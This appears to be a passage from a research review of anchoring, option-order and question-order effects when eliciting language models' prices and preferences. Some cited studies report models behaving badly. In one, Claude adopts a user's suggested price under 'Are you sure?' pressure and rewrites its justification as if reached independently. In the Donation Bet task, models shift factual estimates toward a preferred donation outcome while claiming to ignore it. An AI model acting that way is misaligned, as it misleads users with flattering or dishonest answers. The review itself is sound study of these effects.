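The size of the errors suggests that some of the high correlations reflect large shifts. A model that repeated the anchors exactly would miss the list prices by about $42 after the high anchor and $38 after the low one. If it also missed by $20 in the control version, its average error across the three versions would be about $33. Llama 3 70B's average error was $33.16, but Llama 2 70B's was $17.57.

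Wadi and Fredette read such differences as evidence that newer models are worse at pricing. But these averages combine the anchored prompts with the control ones. On the control prompts alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer to the list prices than Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and the order reversed only when the anchored answers were included. The newer models seem to have followed the anchor more closely rather than lost their knowledge of prices. The SynAnchors comparison of factual questions shows the opposite pattern.

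One possible explanation is that weak models never receive the anchor because they fail to work out the price. The prompt doesn't state the $15 or $95, so the model has to get it from the last two digits of a longer number. A version with the price written out would test this. Newer models might also know more about the famous original experiment and repeat its participants' answers.

The social security number carries no information about the product, so this is the closest of these studies to a test with a bare number. But the first question presents the number as a possible price, and the model's yes or no stays in the conversation. A model that had agreed to pay $95 would contradict itself by naming a maximum of $50. Researchers could separate the effect of the number from the effect of the earlier answer by mentioning the number without the purchase question, or by inserting a yes in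 some conversations and a no in others.

If the anchoring effect lasted through a search in one conversation, a search that started at $95 would end about 2.5 times as high as one that started at $15. If each offer were made in a fresh context, only that offer could influence the model, and the yes-or-no answers might not change at all.

### An opponent's opening offer

A negotiation resembles an iterative search, except that an opponent who wants a particular result chooses each next amount. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a paper on a benchmark and training method for bargaining models, compares seller openings of $550 and $520 for a camera. The higher opening generally led to a higher final price, and the average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini sometimes reversed their own concessions, so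 their offers are a poor guide to any fixed limit on what they would pay.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 items, twice per item in each condition. Each side had a target price. In one condition, the seller was told to open above its target, but not by how much. In another, the seller had the same instructions and the buyer knew about the tactic.

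The researchers report utilities, which the table converts into final prices. A value of 0 means the price equalled the buyer's target, and 1 means it equalled the seller's.

| Model on both sides | No tactic | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

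Telling the seller to open high raised the average price for every model, and warning the buyer undid only part of the increase. Buyers did not generally report being less satisfied. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers gave slightly higher satisfaction ratings on average after paying more, perhaps because they had talked the seller down from a higher price.

However, the seller's instructions may have changed more than its first offer. In one apartment example, the seller opened at $2,550 without the tactic and settled for $2,150. With the tactic, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, so the seller may also have bargained harder. Giving the seller a fixed script would isolate the effect of the opening price.

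Takenami and colleagues also replaced the buyers with reasoning models. The next table shows how much the seller's tactic raised the price, as a fraction of the distance between the two targets. GPT-4o was the seller for the first two buyers, and Qwen2.5 for the others.

| Buyer | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
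| QwQ | 0.18 | 0.00 |

QwQ was significantly less affected than Qwen2.5, whether or not it was warned about the tactic. The other reasoning model, o1, did better than GPT-4o only with the warning. The comparison between QwQ and Qwen2.5 is more informative because QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5. For buyers that haven't been warned, the evidence that reasoning weakens the effect therefore comes mainly from that pair of models.

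Even this may not be evidence about anchoring. Both reasoning models got better prices before the seller used any tactic, so they may simply bargain better. The buyer also learns from the warning that the opening price is inflated, so it is sensible to discount that price.

Bargaining can produce the same result as anchoring because an opening price is a clue to what the seller will accept. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2,500 for the apartment whatever the opening price. The buyer might offer $2,150 if the opening price suggests the seller is flexible and $2,450 if it suggests the seller will hold out for more. The final price would then depend on the opening price even though the buyer's valuation had not changed.

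To distinguish anchoring from bargaining, researchers could show the buyer the opening offer in a separate conversation and ask for its private limit, telling it that the seller will never see the answer. If the final price depends on the opening offer but the private limit does not, bargaining is the better explanation. Researchers could also tell the buyer that a computer drew the opening price at random, so that the price gives no information about the seller or the item.

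In a search over values, a model might also treat the successive offers as a negotiation. Researchers could state in the prompt that the amounts come from a fixed schedule and that refusing will not lead to better terms.

### A suggestion from the user

A model advising a user has no opponent to bargain with, but it may defer to the user. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to act as pricing strategists and price a product from a detailed brief. The prompt also included a price suggested by an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm. Some suggestions matched the model's own recommendation. The lowest was $10, below the unit cost of $12, and the highest was $160. The study collected more than 350,000 recommendations.

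Both models followed a suggestion less as it became harder to justify economically. Claude generally gave more weight to suggestions from more credible sources. But for GPT-5.4 Mini, the source mattered most when the suggested price matched the model's own recommendation. When the suggested price was further from that recommendation, the price mattered more than who had suggested it, which is closer to what one would expect from an anchor.

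A consulting firm may know more than an intern about what customers will pay, so a model could have good reason to give the firm's suggestion more weight. Therefore, a model isn't necessarily deferring when a more credible source influences it more. The effects of information and deference are easier to separate when someone challenges the model's answer without offering new evidence.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested this with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" that repeated the suggested price and its source. A single follow-up often moved Claude's recommendation almost exactly to the suggested price, except for the least plausible suggestions. Claude also rewrote its justification as if it had reached the new price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its recommendations more cautiously and still resisted most prices that didn't fit the brief, even after repeated challenges.

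When the suggested price was far from Claude's own but still plausible, repeated challenges split its answers into two groups, one matching the suggestion exactly and the other staying near the original recommendation. Very few answers fell in between. This suggests that Claude either gave in or held its position, since a steady pull towards the anchor should have moved most answers part of the way.

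An average would hide the difference between a model that moves partway toward the user's price and one that sometimes adopts it outright. Suppose a model recommends $40 and the user suggests $80. If the model keeps its price in half of 100 conversations and adopts the user's in the other half, the average is $60. A model that answered $60 every time would have the same average, so the index calculated from the two averages would also be the same. Researchers need to look at the individual answers before they describe a shift as anchoring.

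Under sustained pressure, Claude still resisted the $10 price in 87% of the conversations that had not already been resolved, compared with 19% for the $160 price. Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the two prices equally indefensible, but $10 is below cost, which gives Claude a clearer reason to refuse. When the prices were less extreme, Claude gave in almost every time, whether they were high or low, so this result is not good evidence that high anchors are stronger in general.

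Making the brief vaguer, or removing information about costs and profit margins, left the effects largely unchanged. If uncertainty about the right price were the main cause, the suggestions should have had more influence when the models had less information. Deference would explain the result more easily, although removing the details may not have made the models less certain.

The clearest way to separate deference from anchoring is to test a case where they would move the price in opposite directions. For example, a user could mention that someone suggested $80 and add that this seems far too high. A model that defers to the user should lower its price, while an anchored model should still move towards $80. Researchers could also ask "Are you sure?" without repeating the number. Any change in the price would then be a response to the challenge itself.

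This matters when a search runs in one conversation, because its questions become very similar near the indifference point. A model that has just refused $220,000 of damage might treat an offer of $210,000 as a request to reconsider. It would then change its answer because of the apparent challenge, not because the lower amount was acceptable. Asking each question in a fresh context would remove this risk.

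### A threshold with something at stake

A number can also influence a model's answer when answers on one side of it lead to a better outcome. In the Donation Bet task from *Value Leakage*, a user has a bet with a friend about whether a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, is above or below a threshold. In one version, an answer above the threshold sends money to a good cause and an answer below it sends money to a bad one. The other version reverses the causes. The user asks for the most accurate estimate and doesn't suggest that the threshold is a likely answer.

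Because the threshold is the same in both versions, any systematic difference in the estimates must come from the donation. Most of the models tested gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold was good. GPT models were less biased than Claude models, but the researchers note that this may be because GPT models value the donation less.

In one conversation, the good cause would receive the money if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million spots. The summary of its reasoning shows estimates of 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. It reached the lower figures mainly by reducing its estimate of spots per giraffe from about 450 to about 300, while still stating that it would ignore the bet. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, explicitly wrote that it should aim above its threshold of 16.5 million to support the good cause, and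 it answered 27 million.

Opus 4.6 started from its own estimate and stopped adjusting once it had passed the threshold. The same behavior could explain Claude Opus 4.8's results even if no anchoring occurred.

Averaging the two versions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model's honest estimate is 50 million, and it changes that estimate only when it needs to in order to help the good cause, moving it just past the threshold.

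| Threshold | Good cause needs a higher answer | Good cause needs a lower answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 50 million | 19 million | 34.5 million |
| 80 million | 81 million | 50 million | 65.5 million |

The averages would give an anchoring index of 0.52, although this model is not anchored. Comparing the two answers of 50 million is more useful, because in both cases the honest estimate already helps the good cause and the model has no reason to change it. If those answers differed in a real experiment, with the lower one after the threshold of 20 million, anchoring would be a better explanation. A simpler control would mention the threshold without attaching a donation to it.

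A model asked how many dollars of damage it would accept to prevent an injury may care about the outcome, and a researcher would want its answer to reflect that. The result is distorted if the model chooses its answers to push the search towards a result it prefers, such as by refusing every offer because it dislikes putting a price on injuries.

### Scores from an earlier judge

The case furthest from a value search is a model that grades another model's work. Developers use such judges to filter content and to decide when a text needs more revision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The judges saw each text with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with a note that also gave the attempt number and an earlier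 score.

The researchers drew the earlier score at random from 0 to just under the 4 needed for acceptance. The text never changed, so the score carried no information about its quality. The researchers didn't tell the judges this, so treating the score as a genuine earlier evaluation would have been reasonable. The table compares the judges' scores with and without this history.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
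|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average score fell for seven of the eight models by more than the uncertainty from the choice of texts, though only narrowly for two. The increases in acceptance at the bottom of the table could be due to chance. Scores for code reviews changed least, by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning and a warning to disregard the history on the numerical scoring task, and neither reduced the effect.

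If this is anchoring, an anchor of 1 should pull a judge's score lower than an anchor of 3.5. In a closer analysis of selected tasks, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that adding the history markedly changed the probabilities of different scores, but varying the earlier score below 4 made comparatively little further difference. The pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1 and appeared partly in Llama-3.2-3B. The judges may therefore have responded mainly to the fact that an earlier evaluator had rejected the text.

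A second experiment shows that the effect doesn't require a number. Using human-labeled company data, the researchers told judges about an earlier classification instead of an earlier score. This prevented 48% of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made to wrong labels, and changed about 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label supplied. A label has no numerical value that could pull an estimate up or down, so deference to an earlier verdict is a more natural explanation.

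To isolate the effect of the number, the researchers would have to change only the earlier score and keep the attempt number and the rest of the note the same. They would also have to include earlier scores above 4, which should lead an anchored judge to score a text higher than it otherwise would. If they attached the same number to an unrelated text, the judge would see no earlier verdict on the text it was grading, and any remaining pull towards that number would be much stronger evidence of anchoring.

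## Effects of option order and question order

A search in which the model chooses between two options at each step can go wrong even when no number in the prompt acts as an anchor, because the order of the options can affect the choice. In the extreme case, the model always picks the first option. The problem is harder to notice when a model responds to large differences in amount but chooses by order when the options are similar in value, as they are in most of the questions in a search.

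### Order effects as indifference

*Utility Engineering* gives an example of this behavior, in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. At $10,000 it took the money whichever option came first, and at $1,000 it took the car. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, so it chose whichever option was labeled A.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so a model without a preference still had to give one of them, and a simple way to do that was to always give the same letter. In a sample of pairs on which the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Order effects were rarer in larger models, which had clear preferences on more pairs.

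The paper's method turns such answers into ties. It puts each pair to the model in both orders, usually ten times per order at temperature 1, and pools the answers. If the model says "A" all twenty times, each outcome gets ten votes. The researchers then fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

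Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ² is the variance of that value, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. A tie moves the two averages closer together. If the researchers had used only one order, the same string of "A"s would have looked like a certain preference for the first outcome.

To test the indifference account, they fitted the statistical model with and without pooling the two orders and compared how well each version predicted held-out choices. Pooling gave much better predictions for a wide range of language models. This is a good reason to pool, but it doesn't show that the language models were indifferent. The statistical model has no term for position, so removing the influence of position from the data should improve the fit whether a language model had no preference or had a slight preference that position overrode.

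### Preferences that order can reverse

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found a way to distinguish these two possibilities. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so a slight preference stays hidden if the effect of position is stronger. At temperature 1, the model's answers vary, and a slight preference shows up as an imbalance in the pooled answers from both orders.

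Suppose a model is choosing a paint colour for a child's room and blue has a value of 5. Whichever colour comes first gains 0.2, and at temperature 1 it also gains or loses a random amount of up to 0.4. The middle row of the table is Yin and colleagues' example, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to a larger difference and to no difference.

| Value of green | Temperature 0, blue first | Temperature 0, green first | Green's share at temperature 1, both orders | Preference for green |
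|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Green | Green | 81% | Robust |
| 5.1 | Blue | Green | 62.5% | Fragile |
| 5.0 | Blue | Green | 50% | None (indifferent) |

At temperature 0, the last two rows are identical. At temperature 1, the model in the middle row picks green 37.5% of the time when blue comes first and 87.5% of the time when green comes first, for an average of 62.5%. Detecting a fragile preference requires repeated sampling, because only a robust one survives a change of order at temperature 0.

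Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on pairs of colours at four levels of quality, using pairs in which neither colour won consistently. At temperature 0, all three models picked the same position at least 98% of the time at every level. At temperature 1, with 50 answers per order, eight of the twelve combinations of model and level showed a significant preference for one colour, where chance alone would produce fewer than one. In those eight cases, the model at temperature 0 chose the less preferred colour about half the time, purely because of its position in the prompt. Comparisons of résumés gave similar results, and in one pair a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

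The chosen option was "inferior" only by the model's own preferences at temperature 1, and usually not by much. The remaining four combinations may not be cases of indifference either. A 60 to 40 split in 100 answers falls just short of significance, so the test would miss many weak preferences. If a model's preferences can have any strength, exact indifference would be unlikely, and with enough samples most "indifferent" pairs would probably turn out to be fragile. The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests, since what *Utility Engineering* calls indifference may often be a preference too weak to matter much.

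The direction of the order effect is harder to reconcile with a fixed way of expressing indifference, such as answering "A" whenever the model has no preference. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With colours, GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first in the top two levels and the second in the bottom two. When choosing among three colours at the second-lowest level, it always picked the middle one at temperature 0. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare options with an implicit standard, which inflates good options and penalises poor ones, but they don't see how this would explain the preference for the middle.

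The indifference account fits the car example well, because GPT-4o chose consistently once the amount changed enough. Fragile preferences better explain the paint colours, where repeated sampling revealed a preference that position had hidden. Since *Utility Engineering* samples at temperature 1, pooling its answers should also reveal many fragile preferences, but it will miss those of a model that still answers "A" almost every time at that temperature.

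Strong position effects can also hide a model's preferences between people. When GPT-4o-mini compared two résumés at temperature 0, it chose the candidate in the favoured position 93.6% of the time if both candidates were the same gender, and 92.8% of the time if one was a man and the other a woman. The model slightly preferred women overall, but a researcher who used only one order would have seen almost nothing except the effect of position.

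### How order can make the start matter

GPT-4o's answers about the car show how much order could affect a search. Suppose the model chooses by position whenever the sum is from $2,000 to $5,000, an invented range that is consistent with those answers. A staircase search raises the sum by $500 when the model chooses the car and lowers it by $500 when the model chooses the money.

| How each offer appears | Result from $1,000 | Result from $10,000 |
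|---|---|---|
| Money always first | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| Money always second | $5,250 | $5,250 |
| Both orders, stopping when the answers disagree | $2,000 | $5,000 |

When the money is always listed first, the model chooses it at $2,000 and above, so the search prices the car between $1,500 and $2,000. When the money is always listed second, the model chooses it only above $5,000. Reversing the order triples the car's price, while the starting value makes no difference in either order.

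If a researcher shows every offer in both orders and stops at the first tie, the search ends at whichever edge it reaches first of the range where option order decides the model's choice. The result then depends on the starting value, even though no number has influenced the model. If the researcher instead picks the order at random at each step, the model's answers inside that range are like coin tosses. The search moves up and down at random there, and a short search will probably end near the side from which it entered.

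### When a label looks like a value

Order effects can also make a model appear to hold a value it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this problem in an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto. He had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, for instance three elderly pedestrians or its three younger passengers. The models chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", and Takemoto calculated how each characteristic of the people affected the choice.

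The characteristics were unevenly distributed between the two labels, so a preference for a label can look like a preference for a characteristic. Suppose a model ignores the people and picks Case 1 60% of the time. If Case 1 spares the young in 70% of scenarios, the model will spare them in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of scenarios. It would seem to favour the young slightly, and with 50,000 scenarios the result would be highly statistically significant.

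Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama-2-7B-chat almost exactly. The model had chosen Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. When they regenerated the scenarios with a balanced distribution, some models no longer had significant preferences on several characteristics. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" also changed models' decisions, often reversing them.

*Utility Engineering* reports much more stable results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their rankings of outcomes correlated strongly when the option labels changed, for example from A and B to Red and Blue or 1 and 2. But the researchers pooled both option orders before calculating the rankings, which would have removed much of the instability. Also, a search for an indifference point measures the distances between outcomes, which can change even if the rankings stay the same.

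### Separating the verdict from the word

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, but swapping the options does not fully solve it. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" is affirming the proposition, using the word "yes" and choosing the option in a particular position in the prompt. A bias in its answers could come from any of the three.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated them using 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to cause a harm or break a rule for the greater good. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, counting different reasoning settings separately. Each of the 1.35 million questions was asked in a fresh context, and the main results use the 18 dilemmas that all the models would answer.

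The basic tool is a balanced pair of questions. One asks whether the model approves of a course of action, and the other asks whether it opposes the same course. A consistent model that says "yes" to one says "no" to the other. The bias is the probability that the model endorses the course when endorsing it requires a "yes", minus the probability when endorsing it requires a "no". Huang measured this bias with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. An effect of position changes direction between the two versions, while an effect of the word does not, so:

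position effect = (bias with "yes" first − bias with "no" first) / 2

word effect = (bias with "yes" first + bias with "no" first) / 2

The two effects add up to the bias measured when "yes" is listed first. The word effect still includes any tendency to affirm, because "yes" is always the affirmative answer. To isolate that tendency, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and independently varied the question, the meaning of each label and the order. Huang calls the remaining preference for the affirmative answer, whatever the question, "verdict attachment."

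| Configuration | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when doing so required answering "yes". The model was drawn to the word "no" and to the option printed last, but the last column shows no strong tendency to reject courses of action. Some of Sonnet's and Haiku's answers were unusable, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.

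Luna's bias in yes-or-no questions was close to zero, so an ordinary check would not detect a problem. With neutral labels, however, it had a strong bias toward affirming, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. A bias against the word "yes" had presumably cancelled this out in the yes-or-no questions. The bias toward affirming appeared with numbers, symbols and other labels at every level of reasoning Huang tested. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, with verdict attachments of 0.26 and 0.32 in two configurations.

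A search could therefore end at a different price depending on whether it asks about accepting or refusing, even if it shows the answer labels in both orders. If a researcher asks Luna whether it would accept $200,000 of damage to prevent an injury, with A and B as labels, its preference for affirming makes it more likely to accept. The same preference makes it more likely to refuse when the researcher asks whether it would refuse.

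Every configuration had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero. However, Huang displays about a dozen effects for each configuration and did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so one false positive per configuration would not be unusual. The evidence for the largest effects is much stronger.

### Why the effects are largest near indifference

Average biases can hide how much a question's format matters for close decisions. Huang had each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 versions, and took the difference in acceptability as the model's stance, θ. The probability of endorsing a course in a balanced pair of questions is then roughly

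p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, m is the shift that the format causes, and s measures how gradually the model moves from rejection to endorsement. The sign depends on which member of the pair the model answers.

Suppose m is 0.4 and s is 0.2. If the model firmly favours the course (θ = 1), it endorses it 99.9% of the time in one version and 95% in the other. If the model is balanced (θ = 0), it endorses the course 88% of the time in one version and 12% in the other. The model is equally susceptible to the format in both cases, but a test made up of easy questions, where the model has a firm preference, would hardly detect the effect.

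Gemini 3 Flash had a small average bias partly because only three of the 18 dilemmas were close decisions for it. The fitted curve suggests two large shifts in opposite directions, towards the word "no" and towards the first option. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also had a small average bias, but 17 dilemmas were close for it and its shift from the word was only −0.03, so its answers depended little on the choice of word.

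An iterative search is more exposed to these effects than a fixed list of dilemmas because it is designed to move towards close decisions. The full shift also appears in its result. In the example, a search for the point where the model endorses a course half the time would end at θ = −0.4 with one question and θ = +0.4 with the other.

The models' stances were fairly stable when Huang avoided yes-or-no answers. In 21 configurations, models wrote their decisions in their own words and other models classified them. These decisions correlated well with the numerical ratings, with a median of 0.87 across dilemmas. But a correlation mainly shows that the models ordered the dilemmas similarly. It would stay high even if one method made every course of action seem more acceptable than the other did, and such a shift would move an indifference point.

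### How common position effects are

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) measured position effects in a wider range of open-weight models. The study used 5,144 situations, including everyday dilemmas and decisions about AI policy, and ran 35 configurations at temperature 0. Models chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders. Only 18 configurations gave enough valid answers to meet the study's criteria, and position significantly affected choices in all of them.

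Ten of these models leaned towards option A and eight leaned away from it. The median effect was small, with the models choosing A about 52% of the time, but individual models ranged from 39% to 66%. These percentages understate how many choices depended on order. A model that chooses consistently picks A exactly half the time when it sees each pair in both orders, so the model that reached 66% must have picked A in both orders for at least 31% of the pairs. A model that picks A in both orders for some pairs and B in both orders for equally many others will score 50% and appear to have no position effect.

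The direction and size of the effect do not seem to be fixed traits of a developer's models. In Huang's yes-or-no questions, the Gemini models leaned towards the first option, and the Claude models with sizeable effects leaned towards the last. With other labels, the same model sometimes leaned the other way. A correction measured with one prompt may therefore worsen the results of another.

### Reasoning models

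Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on risky choices in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. The order of the gambles strongly influenced conversational models such as GPT-4.1, while reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made nearly the same choices in either order. Comparisons between related open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of this difference. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model.

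The study used only three basic pairs of gambles. In one, the model chose between a 33% chance of winning 100 and a 34% chance of winning 96. The average payoffs, 33.00 and 32.64, are close, but a model that correctly maximizes average payoff will choose the first gamble. The reasoning models mostly did choose the higher average payoff. They may have resisted order effects because they could calculate which gamble was better, whereas no such calculation can settle how much property damage is worth accepting to prevent an injury.

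In Huang's moral dilemmas, which test this more directly, reasoning reduced only some effects. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's bias by 0.70 and Claude Opus 5's by 0.28. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its position effect but kept its word effect. As Luna's reasoning setting rose, its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its ordinary yes-or-no bias hardly changed, so anyone measuring only that bias would have missed the improvement.

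Models also do not always reason when asked to. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers. Researchers who report that reasoning did not change order effects should therefore check how much reasoning the model produced.

### Earlier questions in the same conversation

Huang asked each question in a fresh context, so earlier questions couldn't affect the answers, but the study also can't show how much they would have if the questions had shared a context. Few researchers have measured how one question about values changes the answer to the next.

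In Armstrong's experiment, switching the first answer inserted for a model often changed the model's next answer. This is the best controlled test of an earlier turn's influence. The earlier question stayed the same, so the experiment tests only the effect of the earlier answer. Its questions, such as whether chess is a sport, are also very different from questions about trading money against injuries.

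Wadi and Fredette instead varied the earlier question. Models generally named a higher maximum price for a product when the earlier question had them consider a higher price. An earlier question can therefore change a later valuation. But the earlier question contained an anchor, and the experiment did not reverse the order of the two questions.

A test of order alone would keep both questions the same. A researcher could ask a model to price a broken arm and then a death, reverse the order in another conversation, and ask each question in a fresh context for comparison. If the price of the broken arm fell only when that question came second, the earlier question would have caused the drop. Kang's audit of question order in a small Qwen model suggests two precautions. The researcher has to vary what the answer labels mean, because their meaning changed several of Kang's results. The questions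 also have to be close decisions for the model, because an earlier question has little room to change an answer the model is nearly certain of, as Kang's model usually was.

Agreement between a model's earlier and later answers does not prove that the earlier ones influenced the later ones. Chetvergov and colleagues had models respond freely to a situation and later choose between their own response and a prewritten one. They scored a comparison +1 if the model chose its own response in both orders, −1 if it chose the prewritten one in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own responses, with a median score of 0.79. A model may give matching answers because it has the same inclination each time, or because it prefers its own writing style. Inserting an answer that the model never gave, as Armstrong did, avoids this ambiguity.

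Some critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that a model's values might change after a long conversation. The researchers replied that they had tested this with logs from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software. They showed the models a description of a fault, part of the program and the model's attempted repair, then asked their usual preference questions. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly with those from questions asked alone. The researchers also measured the values of seven outcomes at ten points as the models saw more of this material. GPT-4o-mini's values showed almost no trend, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

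This is evidence that a long stretch of unrelated technical text does little to change these two models' preferences. It doesn't show how earlier questions about values would affect them, because the logs contained no such questions. In a search within one conversation, by contrast, every earlier turn concerns the same trade-off.

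## Whether an answer that depends on the start expresses a preference

Suppose a search prices an injury at $60,000 when it starts low and at $215,000 when it starts high. Both figures are stated preferences, but a sceptic can argue that neither expresses a real preference. The argument has three premises:

1. A preference does not vary with irrelevant features of the question.
2. The starting value of a search is an irrelevant feature.
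3. The stated value varies with the starting value.

If all three are true, the stated value is not a preference. This conclusion applies only to the two figures. A model that from every start accepts $1,000 of damage and refuses $1 billion still has a preference, even if it has no settled view about the amounts in between.

### Testing the premises

The third premise is a claim about how models behave, and the only direct evidence for it is Becquey and colleagues' search for a model's idea of justice. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) provides indirect evidence from 100 simulated negotiations in which models bargained with copies of themselves. The final settlement closely tracked the first offer at both low and high temperatures. But as in other negotiations, bargaining rather than anchoring could explain this.

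Two searches with different results don't establish the premise either, since the searches' limited reach alone can produce the difference. The sceptic has to show that the model's answer to the same question changes with the start, for example that it accepts $100,000 of damage after a high start and refuses it after a low one.

The first premise is too strict if it rules out any variation, because every measurement has some error. Suppose the starting values are $1,000 and $1 million. If the results are $95,000 and $105,000, the logarithmic anchoring index is 0.01, and it would be odd to deny that the model has a preference of about $100,000. If the results are $3,000 and $900,000, the index is 0.83 and the results reflect little besides the starting values. There is no natural cut-off between these cases, so the sceptical argument gets gradually stronger as the index rises.

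The premise is also about preferences, whereas a search records answers. A search could distort a definite preference, just as a bathroom scale on a thick carpet gives the wrong reading for a definite weight. Methods that need no starting value, such as a fixed list of offers in random order, could test this. If several such methods agreed on one figure, the preference would be real and the search would have distorted it.

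The second premise fails if the model can learn something useful from the start. A model that books travel could take a first offer of $10,000 for a hotel room as a sign that its user is rich, and reasonably spend more on the user's behalf. Its beliefs about the user would change, but it would still aim to serve the user. This explanation is less plausible when the model is asked how it itself weighs an injury against damage, since the questioner's expectations don't make the injury any better or worse.

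Researchers could test this objection by telling the model that a computer drew the first offer at random, as they would in a negotiation. They could also mention both starting values at the start of every search, in varying order, so that the model has the same information each time. If the answers still differed with the starting point after both changes, that would support the sceptic.

### A range of acceptable amounts

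A model might firmly accept up to $50,000 of damage to prevent an injury, firmly refuse anything above $250,000, and have no settled view in between. A search that starts low could then end at $60,000, and one that starts high could end at $215,000. On this reading, the model's preference is the whole range, and the starting value only determines where in that range the search ends. *Utility Engineering* similarly interprets order effects as a sign that the model is indifferent.

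This objection makes three predictions:

- Searches from very different starts should all end within the same limits. A search that starts at $10 million should still finish at or below $250,000, and a result of $3 million would mean that the range itself had moved.
- In fresh contexts, the model's choices should be about evenly split throughout the range once researchers balance the order of the options.
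- If the prompt allows a neutral answer, the model should use it inside the range but not outside it.

But a range this wide can't be ordinary indifference, which ends when either option gets slightly better. If the model were indifferent between the injury and $60,000 of damage, and also between the injury and $215,000 of damage, it would have to be indifferent between the two amounts, and it presumably prefers less damage.

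The alternative is incommensurability, in which the model neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), this occurs only when an agent's preferences are incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked. Money and injuries aren't incommensurable for a model just because they differ in kind, since a shopper may be exactly indifferent between two baskets of apples and oranges. Researchers can test for indifference by improving one option slightly and checking whether the model now chooses it. If the model remains undecided after large improvements, it has a preference at the extremes but no single exchange rate.

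*Mind the Gap* provides the best evidence that forced choice hides missing or weak preferences. The researchers ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. One ranking came from the model's direct comparisons of the values, and the other came from its decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas where the values conflicted. When both methods forced a choice, how closely the two rankings matched varied greatly from model to model.

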